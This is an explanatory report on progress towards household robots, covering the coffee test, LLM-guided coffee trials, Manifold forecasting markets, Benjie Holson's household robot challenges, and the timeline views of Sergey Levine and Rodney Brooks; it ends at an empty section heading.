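Robots have been fetching coffee for years. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* describes a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, that used a lift to reach a coffee shop. It drove around obstacles or waited for them to clear, and it tried the lift buttons again if nothing happened within 30 seconds. However, the staff made the coffee and put the cup in the robot's hand, which could slip off the cup if they didn't push it in fully.

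Moving through buildings is now the most mature part of the test, according to Epoch AI's review, but private homes are harder. Alper Canberk, of the household-robot company Sunday, told the television station WFTV that robots have to understand a home as a changing environment, and that people tend to think of home navigation only as planning paths and avoiding obstacles. A robot making coffee must also remember which cupboards it has already searched.

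A robot searching a kitchen has to open cupboards and drawers. Researchers from New York University, Meta and the company Hello Robot trained models to open doors and drawers and pick up a few kinds of object. The models succeeded 90 percent of the time in unfamiliar places, according to OODA Loop's *AI models let robots carry out tasks in unfamiliar environments*. At that rate, a robot that had to open four cupboards or drawers to find a mug, a spoon and the coffee would open all four on the first try about 66 percent of the time. Retrying would help unless the first attempt had knocked something over.

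In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid carried a cup to a coffee machine, and its vision-language model used camera images to check that the robot had arrived. But the machine was in the robot's own laboratory, and the model recognised the location partly by the carpet.

The biggest gap in passing the coffee test is operating an unfamiliar machine. Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso from morning to night in 2025, but it had practised that task many times. The robot in *ROS-LLM* (2024) responded to the request "can you make me a coffee", but people had written out the steps for it. Neither robot had to work out what an unknown button did. Pod machines, stovetop pots and filter machines need different movements, so skill with one may not carry over to another.

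As of December 2026, no published attempt appears to have combined all the steps in an unfamiliar house. In July, *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), a piece for the investment firm Heptagon Capital, described the task as one robots had yet to achieve. Figure's October model for unfamiliar homes addresses one of the missing capabilities.

### The Edinburgh robot

The best-known attempt is a robot that, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), can prepare coffee "in a busy kitchen". Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) published the details in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*. Their robot was a single arm with seven joints, a gripper, a force sensor and a separate depth camera.

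A person told the robot that they were tired and had friends coming for cake, and asked for a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose coffee, divided the job into steps and wrote a short program for each one, adapting examples from the team's library of movements such as pouring, scooping and opening doors. The robot did not use a VLA. Its design was a modern form of the older one in which a language model selects ready-made skills.

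By measuring the change in weight with a force sensor, the robot could estimate how much water it had poured even when the camera couldn't see into the cup. The estimate was off by about 5 grams in every 100 when the robot poured slowly, and the error approached 20 grams per second when it tilted the kettle faster. The robot could also follow a mug that somebody moved during the task, which would not have been possible with a fixed sequence of movements.

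The demonstration was only a partial attempt at the coffee test, which involves a whole house. The software kept the gripper within a space about 1.1 metres deep, 0.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. Mon-Williams and colleagues call the setting realistic but "reasonably constrained", and they gave the robot prior knowledge of how to handle the kettle, spoon and door handles. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* specifies that the robot made instant coffee, so it didn't have to operate a coffee machine.

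The paper also says little about the robot's reliability. The robot completed the job in "one shot", taking up to four minutes per task, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated attempts. The preprint, *Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that it makes no numerical comparison with other methods based on language models. The published version adds one, in which giving GPT-4 a way to look up examples raised its score from 0.74 to 0.88 on 80 requests. That score measures the accuracy of the written plans, not whether the robot carried them out successfully.

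The most useful reliability figures are for how often the system recognised the team's white cup. It always did so under normal test conditions, about 90 percent of the time when 20 to 30 percent of the cup was hidden, and about 20 percent of the time when 80 to 90 percent was hidden. These figures matter in a full cupboard, where many of the mugs are behind other mugs.

### A language model with a human body

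In 2025 a blogger in London tested how much of the task a language model could do if it didn't have to move anything. The blogger acted as the robot, sending photographs of the flat to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and following its instructions. Claude had never seen the flat and had to find the kitchen first.

Claude mostly knew how to make coffee, but it was bad at recognising objects and searching for them. It mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, even though a jar of instant coffee was right beside it. It told the blogger to heat water in a saucepan because it had not seen the kettle, and it never asked to see the counter where the kettle stood. The blogger sometimes helped by interpreting vague instructions generously. The coffee was fine after the blogger added milk and sugar, which they had found without Claude's help.

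One reader counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from alone, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the whole job. That is one failure per 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the length of task, $t$, that Claude would complete half the time is given by

$$e^{-t/2.3}=0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 2.3 \ln 2 \approx 1.6 \text{ minutes}$$

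With only one trial, the uncertainty is large. The reader's 95 percent interval ran from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

Other people later repeated the experiment in their own homes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes, and its only clear mistake was not mentioning that the kettle's lid had to be open before the tap was turned on. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did badly in a home with an espresso machine. One repeatedly told the person to press a button that was not the power button, then suggested telling the owner that the machine was broken. The homes differed too much for a fair ranking of the models, and at least one was small and tidy. But the trouble with the espresso machine again suggests that an unfamiliar appliance is the hardest part of the task, both to plan for and to operate.

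In all these trials a person opened the doors, gripped the mug and poured the water. Discussing the similar task of making tea in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson said, "Ordering the steps is the easy part." The London trial shows that recognising objects was also hard for at least one leading model in 2025, though the better results since then suggest that models are improving at it. GPT-5.5's success in directing a person to make coffee gives forecasters good reason to expect robots to plan the task well, but no evidence about whether robots could carry out the plan.

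### What counts as a pass on Manifold

Manifold has several markets on the test with the same criteria and different deadlines, including *Will a robot be created*, which asks about a pass before 2029. For a "yes", there must be credible public documentation that a robot has:

- entered an unfamiliar home, found the kitchen and moved around by itself, avoiding obstacles and coping with different lighting and floors;
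- recognised and used kitchen tools, appliances and ingredients;
- followed a sensible order of steps and adjusted to the equipment available;
- produced a properly prepared cup of coffee within 20 minutes.

Somebody must also publish a report on the robot's design and performance, and a scientific journal or relevant news outlet must cover the result.

The criteria set no minimum number of homes and no limit on failed attempts. They apply the word "autonomously" only to moving around the house. The introduction describes the test as a benchmark for autonomous robots, so a remotely controlled arm would probably not count, but a trader could reasonably worry about a dispute. It is also unclear whether instant coffee counts. The criteria list coffee makers and grinders as examples of what the robot should recognise, but a kitchen with only a kettle and a jar of instant coffee might be acceptable.

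Manifold's *Will a human be created*, a market on whether a person will pass the test before 2040, parodies this wording. It copies the criteria almost word for word, with an apology to Matthew Barnett, who wrote the original. It includes the line "no human has been demonstrated to pass The Coffee Test" and requires a public report on the human's design. In July 2025 the market price was 76 percent.

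Nobody doubts that people can make coffee in a strange kitchen, so the missing 24 points must come from other doubts, such as whether anyone would bother to stage and publish such a test, how the market's creator would use the discretion the rules allow, and whether a human can be "created" in the required sense. Some traders may also have been joking. The parody shows that these criteria measure documented success, which can come long after the ability exists, or never. For robots the delay should be short, because a company whose robot passed would want to publicize it. The parody also adds "allegedly" to the claim that 20 minutes is comparable to an average person's time, which is fair, since readers estimated seven minutes for an experienced person.

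### The prices and how well they fit together

The prices in the table come from saved copies of the pages. Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* is a market on the year a robot first passes the test. It divides the years up to 2050 into periods, and the table's two figures from it are running totals across those periods.

| Date | Event | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Pass before 2035 | 92% | 8 |
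| April 2025 | Pass before 2030 | 80% | 14 |
| July 2025 | Pass by the end of 2027 | 38% | 23 |
| July 2025 | Pass by the end of 2030 | 71% | 23 |
| November 2025 | Pass before 2029 | 56% | 18 |
| May 2026 | Pass before 2029 | 73% | 22 |

No two of the separate markets have a saved price from the same day, so their consistency can't be strictly checked. The closest saved prices are about three months apart. In April 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 80 percent. In July, the market on which year the test would be passed implied only a 71 percent chance by the end of 2030, even though that deadline is a year later.

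If both prices had been available at once, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit by buying one share of "by the end of 2030" for 0.71 mana and one of "not before 2030" for 0.20. At least one of the shares must pay 1 mana, so the trader would have spent 0.91 to receive at least 1. But few people would tie up their mana for several years to gain about 10 percent. The market on the year also has no option for "after 2050" or "never", so its figures are, if anything, too high, which makes the gap harder to explain.

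Manifold's January 2025 figure of 92 percent for "before 2035" is easier to reconcile with the July market, which gives about 86 percent if each period's probability is spread evenly over its years. The January market had only eight traders, so the six-point difference means very little.

One trader asked why the price jumped so much between the markets for 2029 and 2030. In November 2025, the "before 2029" price was 56 percent. If the "before 2030" price was still 80 percent then, the difference implied a 24 percent chance that a robot would first pass during 2029. If no robot had passed by the start of 2029, the chance of one passing that year would be better than even. The 56 percent price implied a chance of only about 23 percent a year until then, assuming a constant rate. Progress could speed up that much, but a simpler explanation is that traders neglected one of the markets.

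The "before 2029" price rose by 17 points between the Manifold copies from November 2025 and May 2026. The passage of time alone should have lowered it to about 50 percent, so the gain after adjusting for time was about 23 points. Only four more people had traded, and trading volume had grown by roughly 400 mana, which is tiny compared with the volume in the household-robot market, so one enthusiastic person could have caused the whole rise.

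The comments added between the two copies mention Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an AI agent that acts in virtual 3D worlds, and a video about the robotics company MindOn. Neither comment is about a VLA release. In an older exchange about a newly launched robot, a trader first expected it to pass the test in 2026, but according to a follow-up comment, the company was still collecting training data in its first customers' homes.

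### One success or a hundred kitchens

The same robot can be almost certain to pass one version of the test and to fail another. Gunz quotes a version in which the robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar homes "without making any mistakes". A buyer would probably care more whether it succeeds in most of a hundred unseen kitchens. The next table shows the chance of passing each version for robots of different reliability, assuming all kitchens are equally difficult and results are independent.

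| Success rate per kitchen | At least one success in 20 filmed attempts | Three successes out of three | At least 51 successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 6% | 2% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 22% | 97% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 73% | Almost 100% |

A robot that fails nine times out of ten would probably give its developer a successful film within 20 attempts, and that could be enough for Manifold. The three-home version, though it looks much stricter, also depends on how many times the developer can try. A robot with a 60 percent success rate has a 22 percent chance of succeeding in all three homes in one set, but a 91 percent chance of at least one perfect set in ten. The hundred-kitchen version is the hardest to pass by luck, if the developer must report the first hundred results. It is also by far the most expensive, which may be why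 nobody has run it.

Manifold traders gave the coffee test a 73 percent chance of being passed before 2029, while forecasters gave a competent robot cook, with its 1 percent failure limit, only about 26 percent before 2030. The differences in wording help explain the gap. A 73 percent chance seems defensible if one documented success is enough, because different robots have already done most of the steps and several well-funded companies would welcome the publicity. It would be much too high, on the evidence so far, if a robot had to succeed in most of a hundred kitchens it had never seen. Making coffee requires picking up several objects, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind's humanoid still failed to pick up objects from a table in almost a third of attempts.

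## Benjie Holson's list of household challenges and his revised estimate

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks that he thought would push robots beyond their existing abilities, and promised a medal to the first robot to do each one. Robots completed most of them within about three months. Holson had believed that home robots were at least 15 years away, but by mid-2026 he had lowered his estimate to at least six years.

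Like the coffee test, the list counts a single success, but it splits housework into separate skills, so a failure shows more clearly which ability is missing. According to Koetsier's *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports*, Holson works at Robust AI and used to be a roboticist at Google. He wrote the list after the World Humanoid Robot Games, a sports competition, disappointed him. He thought people cared more about robots that could do their chores.

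### Fifteen tasks beyond folding towels

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson warned against concluding from laundry videos that robots could soon do anything. He thought that basic folding happened to suit training on short teleoperated demonstrations, a method with four general limits:

- Operators could not feel how hard the robot was pushing or twisting, so they had trouble demonstrating tasks that depend on force.
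- Neither the operator nor the network could do much with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing the hand.
- The robot had no sense of touch.
- Its movements were accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which Holson guessed from videos.

These limits matter little when a robot handles a towel, because it can pinch and pull the fabric, a camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. Holson acknowledged exceptions to each limit, including a video of more precise work by the company Generalist, but he chose tasks that he thought would force developers to overcome the limits.

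| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob | Go through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
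| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

The grades mostly follow how much force and finger control a task needs. A self-closing pull door is graded gold because the robot must block it with a second limb or get through before it swings shut. Holson had once programmed a robot to do this, but the robot took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop. In the key task, a key ring is dropped into the robot's hand, and the robot must line up the right key without putting the ring down.

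To win, a developer had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took.

Holson made only a few forecasts in the post. He expected a robot to complete the bronze door challenge by December 2025, and IHMC Robotics won it in October with a time of 18 seconds. He predicted that the dress shirt challenge would take 3 to 10 years. In a later interview with Scientific American, he recalled expecting some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. That doesn't quite fit his written forecast for the shirt, so the remembered timetable is only approximate.

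### Physical Intelligence's attempt

Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December 2025, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. The company had fine-tuned its latest model, based on π0.6, on new recordings of each task. It reported completing the gold-medal tasks in three groups (doors, tools and wet work) and the silver-medal tasks in the other two.

Scientific American counted 11 of the 15 tasks as completed, while Physical Intelligence counted ten. The company excluded an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, because Holson's rules forbid tools, but the magazine probably included it.

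The robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. Their average task progress was 72 percent, so many failed attempts completed part of the task. Physical Intelligence said that the policies were often inconsistent and that it could have done more to raise the success rate, such as using the practice method it had announced in November.

A 52 percent success rate is enough to win medals, because a robot that succeeds that often needs about two attempts, on average, to produce a successful video and has a 97 percent chance of producing one within five. But its owner would have to finish or redo about half the jobs. The 52 percent is also an average, and success rates may differ greatly between tasks such as wiping a counter and opening a dog-poop bag.

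The small amount of training data is more impressive. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings, and the sock took about eight. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had not first been trained on a large collection of robot recordings. It never completed a task and averaged 9 percent progress. The earlier robot training therefore made new skills much easier to add, and a company with such a model could quickly demonstrate more tasks without making any of them dependable.

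Physical Intelligence considered the list a good test because somebody else had chosen the tasks, which does keep the company from picking only favourable ones. But the company collected data for each task after seeing the list, so the result measures how easily its model could learn the tasks rather than what it could already do.

The setup also gave the robots some help. Some worked from a fixed base, although Holson intended the tasks for mobile robots, and the robot in the key task picked the key up from a table. The company didn't expect a mobile base to make the stationary tasks harder, and it also ran the key task on a mobile robot.

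Physical Intelligence does not describe any test of these skills in a new setting. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

### The tasks that remained

Physical Intelligence's ten tasks left out five from Holson's list. IHMC had already completed the round-knob door task, and Sunday Robotics rolled the matched socks. When Holson published his second list in early 2026, he still counted the self-closing push door, dress shirt and orange tasks as unclaimed, along with a strict version of the key task in which the robot uses only the hand that received the key.

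The push door is only a silver task and should be easier for a robot that can manage the gold one, so perhaps nobody had bothered to film it. But Physical Intelligence said its robot was physically incapable of the shirt or orange tasks, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

In April 2026 the Chinese company RobotEra reported that its robot had peeled the orange by hand. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used the tool. RobotEra's robot also used a key in 49 seconds, compared with Physical Intelligence's 66, and turned a sock inside out in 64 seconds after training on 120 examples, where Physical Intelligence had used 176. Holson had said he would accept later challengers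 who were at least 25 percent faster than the current winner, and the key result just meets that condition.

The gmt8press news item *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) describes these results as first places in a global competition. However, Holson's challenge is a list on a blog, and he doesn't appear to have confirmed the results. Neither report gives a success rate. If the orange video meets the rules, the robot has completed one of the last gold tasks, but the video doesn't show how many attempts failed first.

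### What Holson got wrong about cameras and touch

Holson admitted that he had misjudged which tasks current robots could learn. The newsletter article *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints his explanation. He had expected spreading peanut butter and wiping glass to require force feedback. He had also expected handling keys and socks to require a hand with many fingers, and cleaning the gripper to require a robot that could safely get wet. Physical Intelligence did all of these tasks with cameras and simple pincers.

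When Holson visited the company, he learned that its robots had no force sensing at all. They have a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, and he told Scientific American that this lets the network judge force from how things bend. The rubber on the fingers gives way as the robot squeezes. A knife pressed into bread visibly dents it. For a small deflection $x$, the force is roughly

$$F = kx$$

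where $k$ is the stiffness of the material. The network doesn't have to calculate this. It only has to learn, from enough recordings, how far the bread should sink when the peanut butter is spreading properly.

The people who recorded the demonstrations presumably also had to judge force by eye, since the robot had no sensors to relay it to them. If they could do the task that way, the images contained enough information for the network to learn it.

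The method needs a clear view. When Scientific American asked Holson how a robot could find keys in a pocket, where a person relies on touch, he said nobody knew yet. Touch sensors are still more expensive and delicate than cameras, but Figure used them in Helix 02, the model it released soon after Physical Intelligence's results. Roboticists still disagree about how far cameras can replace touch.

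Physical Intelligence explains the tasks' apparent difficulty through Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as chess, is often easy for machines, and the reverse. The company attributes the paradox largely to a shortage of robot data, since people rarely write down how to hold a knife or scrub a pan. On this view, Holson had looked for tasks that robots lacked the right sensors to do, but the main obstacle for many of them was a lack of recordings.

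His original reasoning held up better for the dress shirt. He had predicted that it would be hard to build a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit in a sleeve, and Physical Intelligence gave a similar reason for not trying the task. Its gripper was too wide, a hardware problem that more recordings would not have fixed.

### From at least 15 years to at least six

In the interview, published in Scientific American's July 2026 issue, Holson said he "used to think home robots were at least 15 years away" and now thought "at least six". If the 15 years are counted from his first list and the six from the interview, his earliest date moved from about 2040 to about 2032.

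Both figures are lower limits, so they can't be compared directly with a median. Holson gave no probabilities and didn't define a home robot. The 15-year figure doesn't appear in his 2025 post, so the old and new estimates come from the same conversation. Still, he had published the tasks and some forecasts before the results were known, which makes his account easier to check than most changes of mind.

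Holson cut his forecast by eight or nine years mainly because a useful demonstration in a human space had come much sooner than he expected. By his own estimate, robots had finished nearly all the tasks about a year and three months early, which explains only a small part of the cut. The rest is probably because robots did most of the tasks without better sensors and hands. Holson had expected developers to need those first, which could have taken many years.

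He had also become less sceptical about using language models in robotics, because a VLA built on a pretrained model can recognise a teapot before anyone trains it to pour from one.

The remaining six years or more are mainly for reliability and safety. Holson pointed to the robotaxi company Waymo, which was driving on roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. He estimated that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. For a single task that starts with nine hours of recordings, one step would take 90 hours and two would take 900, or more than five months of full-time work for one operator.

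Robots may not need separate extra data for every task, however. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5 experiments, training on recordings from many homes helped the model do several chores in homes outside its training data. If most of the extra data can serve many tasks, reliability in new places could improve faster than Holson's rule suggests. The 2025 results can't settle this because they don't include a comparison across homes.

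A task that a robot can do reliably may be only a small part of the chore its owner has in mind. One reader of Holson's first post divided laundry into 13 steps, which started with searching the house for children's socks and included emptying the dryer's lint screen. Holson's laundry tasks cover little beyond folding and hanging.

Safety is a separate problem, especially for robots with legs. A humanoid that starts to fall must swing a leg forward very quickly, with a lot of energy, which is dangerous to people nearby. One that loses power falls over. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which he thinks could be safe much sooner. He suspects that humanoid makers hope their robots will be so valuable that society accepts the danger, as it does with cars.

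### The harder second list

Holson published 15 new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. He described robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Patience helps when a robot can spend ten minutes on a sock, but several of the new tasks, such as catching an egg, can't be done slowly.

| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch an egg thrown from at least 3 feet away | Fry an egg sunny side up and plate it | Separate the yolk using the shell |
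| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill | Hammer a nail flush with the wood | Wind up a yo-yo and throw it once |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal a poker hand, then sort it while holding it |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash and pull the bin to the curb | Get into a car and fasten the seat belt |

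The ketchup task allows no residue because several commenters complained that the robots doing tasks from the first list waved a sponge around without cleaning much. Other tasks are hard for people too. Holson slides a fried egg onto a plate unbroken only two times out of three, and changing a duvet cover takes him long enough that his limit of ten times his own time gives a robot 46 minutes.

Holson dropped the ban on sped-up videos because companies kept speeding theirs up, but he still required videos to be uncut. He guessed that turning to page 67 might not be especially hard, but said he had less confidence in such guesses than before.

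Holson's post listed no winners in August 2026, and no robot appears to have won a medal from the second list by December. Robots finished most of the first list in about a third of the time that the second has been out. The new tasks may be much harder, or it may only be that no company has set out to complete them, as Physical Intelligence did with the first list.

The closest published result is for the bed-making challenge. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* (2026) reported that Figure released a video in May 2026 of two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. According to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, both robots ran the same VLA and exchanged no messages. Each watched the other through its cameras as they spread and smoothed a comforter. Holson's challenge also requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet and decorative pillows.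 Figure didn't present the video as an entry or give a success rate.

The robots in that video also opened a lever-handle door and pressed a trash can's pedal with one foot. Holson's trash task is much longer because the robot must pull out the bag, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, and then move the bin.

Some evidence about the hammer is also discouraging. In August, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids at a separate competition broke records in sprints and other sports but struggled to hammer nails. But companies may not have entered their best robots for tool use, so a laboratory that collected data specifically for hammering could do better.

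## Robot-learning researchers and classical roboticists on the timeline

Holson works closely with Rodney Brooks, whose company Robust AI makes wheeled warehouse robots. Brooks has published predictions about robots with specific dates since 2018 and, unlike Holson, has not become more optimistic. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence expects a robot to be able to run a household by about 2030. Ken Goldberg, Levine's colleague at Berkeley, warns that robots lack nearly all the training data they would need to match the progress of chatbots.

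All three have a commercial interest in the answer. Levine's company builds general-purpose robot models, and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages with a mixture of learning and conventional engineering. Brooks, whose company builds wheeled robots, writes that investors have asked why anyone would bother with wheels when walking humanoids will take over most jobs within two years. Each man's forecast favours his own product, so these interests are not a good reason to trust one side over the other.

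### What Levine's 2030 estimate covers

In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Levine said he had in mind a household robot whose owner tells it when to have dinner ready and which day to do the laundry, and asks it to check every Monday what shopping is needed. The robot would then work for six months or a year. If the owner wanted an unfamiliar salad, it would look up the recipe and buy the ingredients. No company has published a test of a robot doing anything close to this.

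Patel asked Levine for the years by which this vision had a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of being realized. Levine did not give them, and said he thought more about when robots would start improving through their own work. He gave the five-year median later, when Patel asked about a machine that would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. He gave no range around that median, so it does not show whether he thought an arrival as late as 2040 was quite likely or very unlikely.

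Levine's median estimate of five years may be closer to a hopeful scenario than to a date he thought robots were equally likely to beat or miss. A median has to allow for plans that fail, but shortly before he settled on five years, Levine said that a single-digit number was reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky" and everything went as planned.

Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work, which would mean robots could do that work in 2030 too. Levine did not accept this, and he declined to estimate what share of physical work robots would do in five years. He compared robots to coding assistants, which began by completing a few lines and gradually took on larger jobs. The 2030 date is for when a robot will be able to run a household, not for when many households will have one.

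### Robots that learn from their own work

Levine's first argument for a short timeline is that a VLA already has some common sense from the language model it is built on. It can work out what a "slippery floor" sign means without having to learn by falling. Levine said that about five years earlier, researchers had basically no idea how to give a machine this kind of common sense.

The next stage is to make a robot good enough at some job that people want to use it for that. Once it is working, it makes mistakes, corrects them and produces data the model can learn from. People can help by taking over the controls or, once the robot has basic skills, by telling it what to do next. Levine said that such spoken instructions noticeably improved π0.5. A better model can do more jobs, so it gets more varied data and improves further. Levine calls this loop a flywheel.

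Patel objected that Google had started its self-driving car project in 2009 and that such cars were only now in real use. Levine replied that machine perception was much better in 2025 than in 2009, and that mistakes in housework usually do less harm. Parents might let a child wash the dishes alone, but not learn to drive alone. A robot that folds a shirt badly can see the problem and try again.

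The argument is weakest on how the loop gets started, because people will not deploy thousands of robots until the robots are useful. In The Peterman Post's *Current State of Humanoid Robotics, China & Future Predictions*, a 2026 interview, Levine said that robots can start earlier in structured workplaces, but they learn less from each hour there because the work varies less. At the extreme, a robot that welds cars all day would produce a great deal of data but learn only to weld cars. Homes offer plenty of variety, he said, but robots have to be safer and more skilled before they can work in them.

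In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine acknowledged that this process was still at an early stage. He described the company's deployments, such as building boxes for a chocolate factory and making coffee in its office, as experiments. He also described a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor and put it away without washing it again. A robot might make a good sandwich nine times out of ten, he said, but the tenth time it drops the sandwich and has to clean the floor. He called dealing with such accidents "basically equivalent to the entirety of the AI problem".

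That is a demanding requirement for something expected by 2030. To do even one task reliably, the robot must be able to do many others, because every failure creates a new task for it to handle.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other companies adapt its latest models to their own robots through a trial version of a cloud service. This could bring the models into many more settings. Whether that wider use improves the shared model, and so leads to further use, depends on how much of the resulting data comes back for training.

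### Levine's earlier and later statements

Before VLAs existed, Levine said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robotics and Machine Learning* that the gap in intelligence between people and the best robots was "very large", and that it was wider where more unexpected events could happen. He gave no date in that exchange.

Levine has since described how a result from Open X-Embodiment, the 2023 project that pooled recordings from many laboratories, changed his expectations. His group sent the trained model back to some of those laboratories to compare with their own systems, and Automated quotes him as saying that its success rate was on average 50 percent better. This surprised Levine because researchers usually tune their own systems very carefully, and it was a large part of the reason for founding Physical Intelligence. The tasks were simple academic ones, but his account is unusually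 direct evidence of a generalist robot policy changing an expert's mind.

His later forecasts have hardly moved:

| Date | Useful work in a structured setting | Work in homes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hoped for one or two years | Five-year median for a full housekeeper |
| 2026 | Possibly "now or next year" | A few more years, but "probably not like a decade" |

The nearer forecast appears to be on schedule, since robots were folding laundry and packing orders for paying customers by February 2026, with remote help. The forecast for homes became vaguer. It originally specified a housekeeper but later covered less-structured work in general, and it is compatible with both 2030 and 2034.

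According to a summary of Invest Like the Best's *Building LLMs for the Physical World* (2026), Levine considers himself more optimistic than established robotics researchers and more pessimistic than robotics entrepreneurs. He expects robots to handle hotel rooms and restaurant kitchens before ordinary homes, with care of children or elderly people coming last. In May he said that no one can reasonably see more than about five to ten years ahead.

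Three notable results came out between the 2025 interviews and the last 2026 interview: the practice method of π*0.6, the completion of most of Holson's household tasks, and π0.7. A forecaster who had already expected such progress had no reason to change the date. Levine said the technology had turned out to be further along than people thought when his company completed most of Holson's list, but he was talking about other people's expectations.

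Levine also named two milestones that are easier to check than a predicted year. One is a robot that starts out mediocre in a setting it was not trained for and improves through its own work until it is robust enough to be useful, without getting stuck at around 50 percent. The other is a robot that uses common sense to undo its own mistakes. One of the company's robots put utensils in the oven when it could not open the cutlery drawer, and Levine wants such a robot to realise that they do not belong there and take them out.

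Karol Hausman and Chelsea Finn, who founded the company with Levine and others, do not appear to have published comparable dates. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Hausman explains that the company has to create its own data. Sequoia also lists, as a main point of the interview, that real deployments expose weaknesses that benchmarks miss. These are reasons to expect a certain path of progress, but not estimates of how long it will take.

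### Brooks's predictions since 2018

Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018 and promised to review the predictions every year until 2050. For robots, he mostly predicted that something would not happen before a given year. He reviewed the predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and again in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| 2018 prediction | Not before | Brooks's view in 2026 |
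|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030, but by 2040 ("I hope!") | Very slow progress on hands with jointed fingers |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | 2026 | Not yet shown |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Date "in real danger" |
| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Date "in real danger" |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Much further away |
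| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house, in use | 2028 | A lot longer than ten years from 2018 |

A "not before" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who wrote 2100 in every row would also have a perfect record, so the number of correct predictions is weak evidence of skill. Brooks's comments on the size of his errors are more useful. In January 2026 he concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had expected more progress on several of these robots than he saw in eight years.

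Rodney Brooks wrote in January 2023, before RT-2, that he expected things to go even more slowly than he had thought in 2018. Slashdot quotes this review in *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*.

In March 2025 Brooks added a forecast for the period up to 2036, which he repeated in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless somebody invents a new kind of mechanical system. He has also written that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

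The first part of Brooks's prediction is hard to test because "pathetic" has no threshold. In January 2026 he explained that dexterity could improve markedly in the next decade and still be pathetic. A robot could therefore become good enough to sell to millions of households without proving him wrong.

Brooks concedes progress elsewhere. In his September 2025 talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025), he called the present a golden age for putting robots to work, thanks to powerful onboard computers and cheap cameras, motors and batteries developed for phones and scooters. He says suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles. He was impressed by how well two small home robots, Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner, find their way around, though neither can handle steps.

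### Touch sensors and wrist cameras

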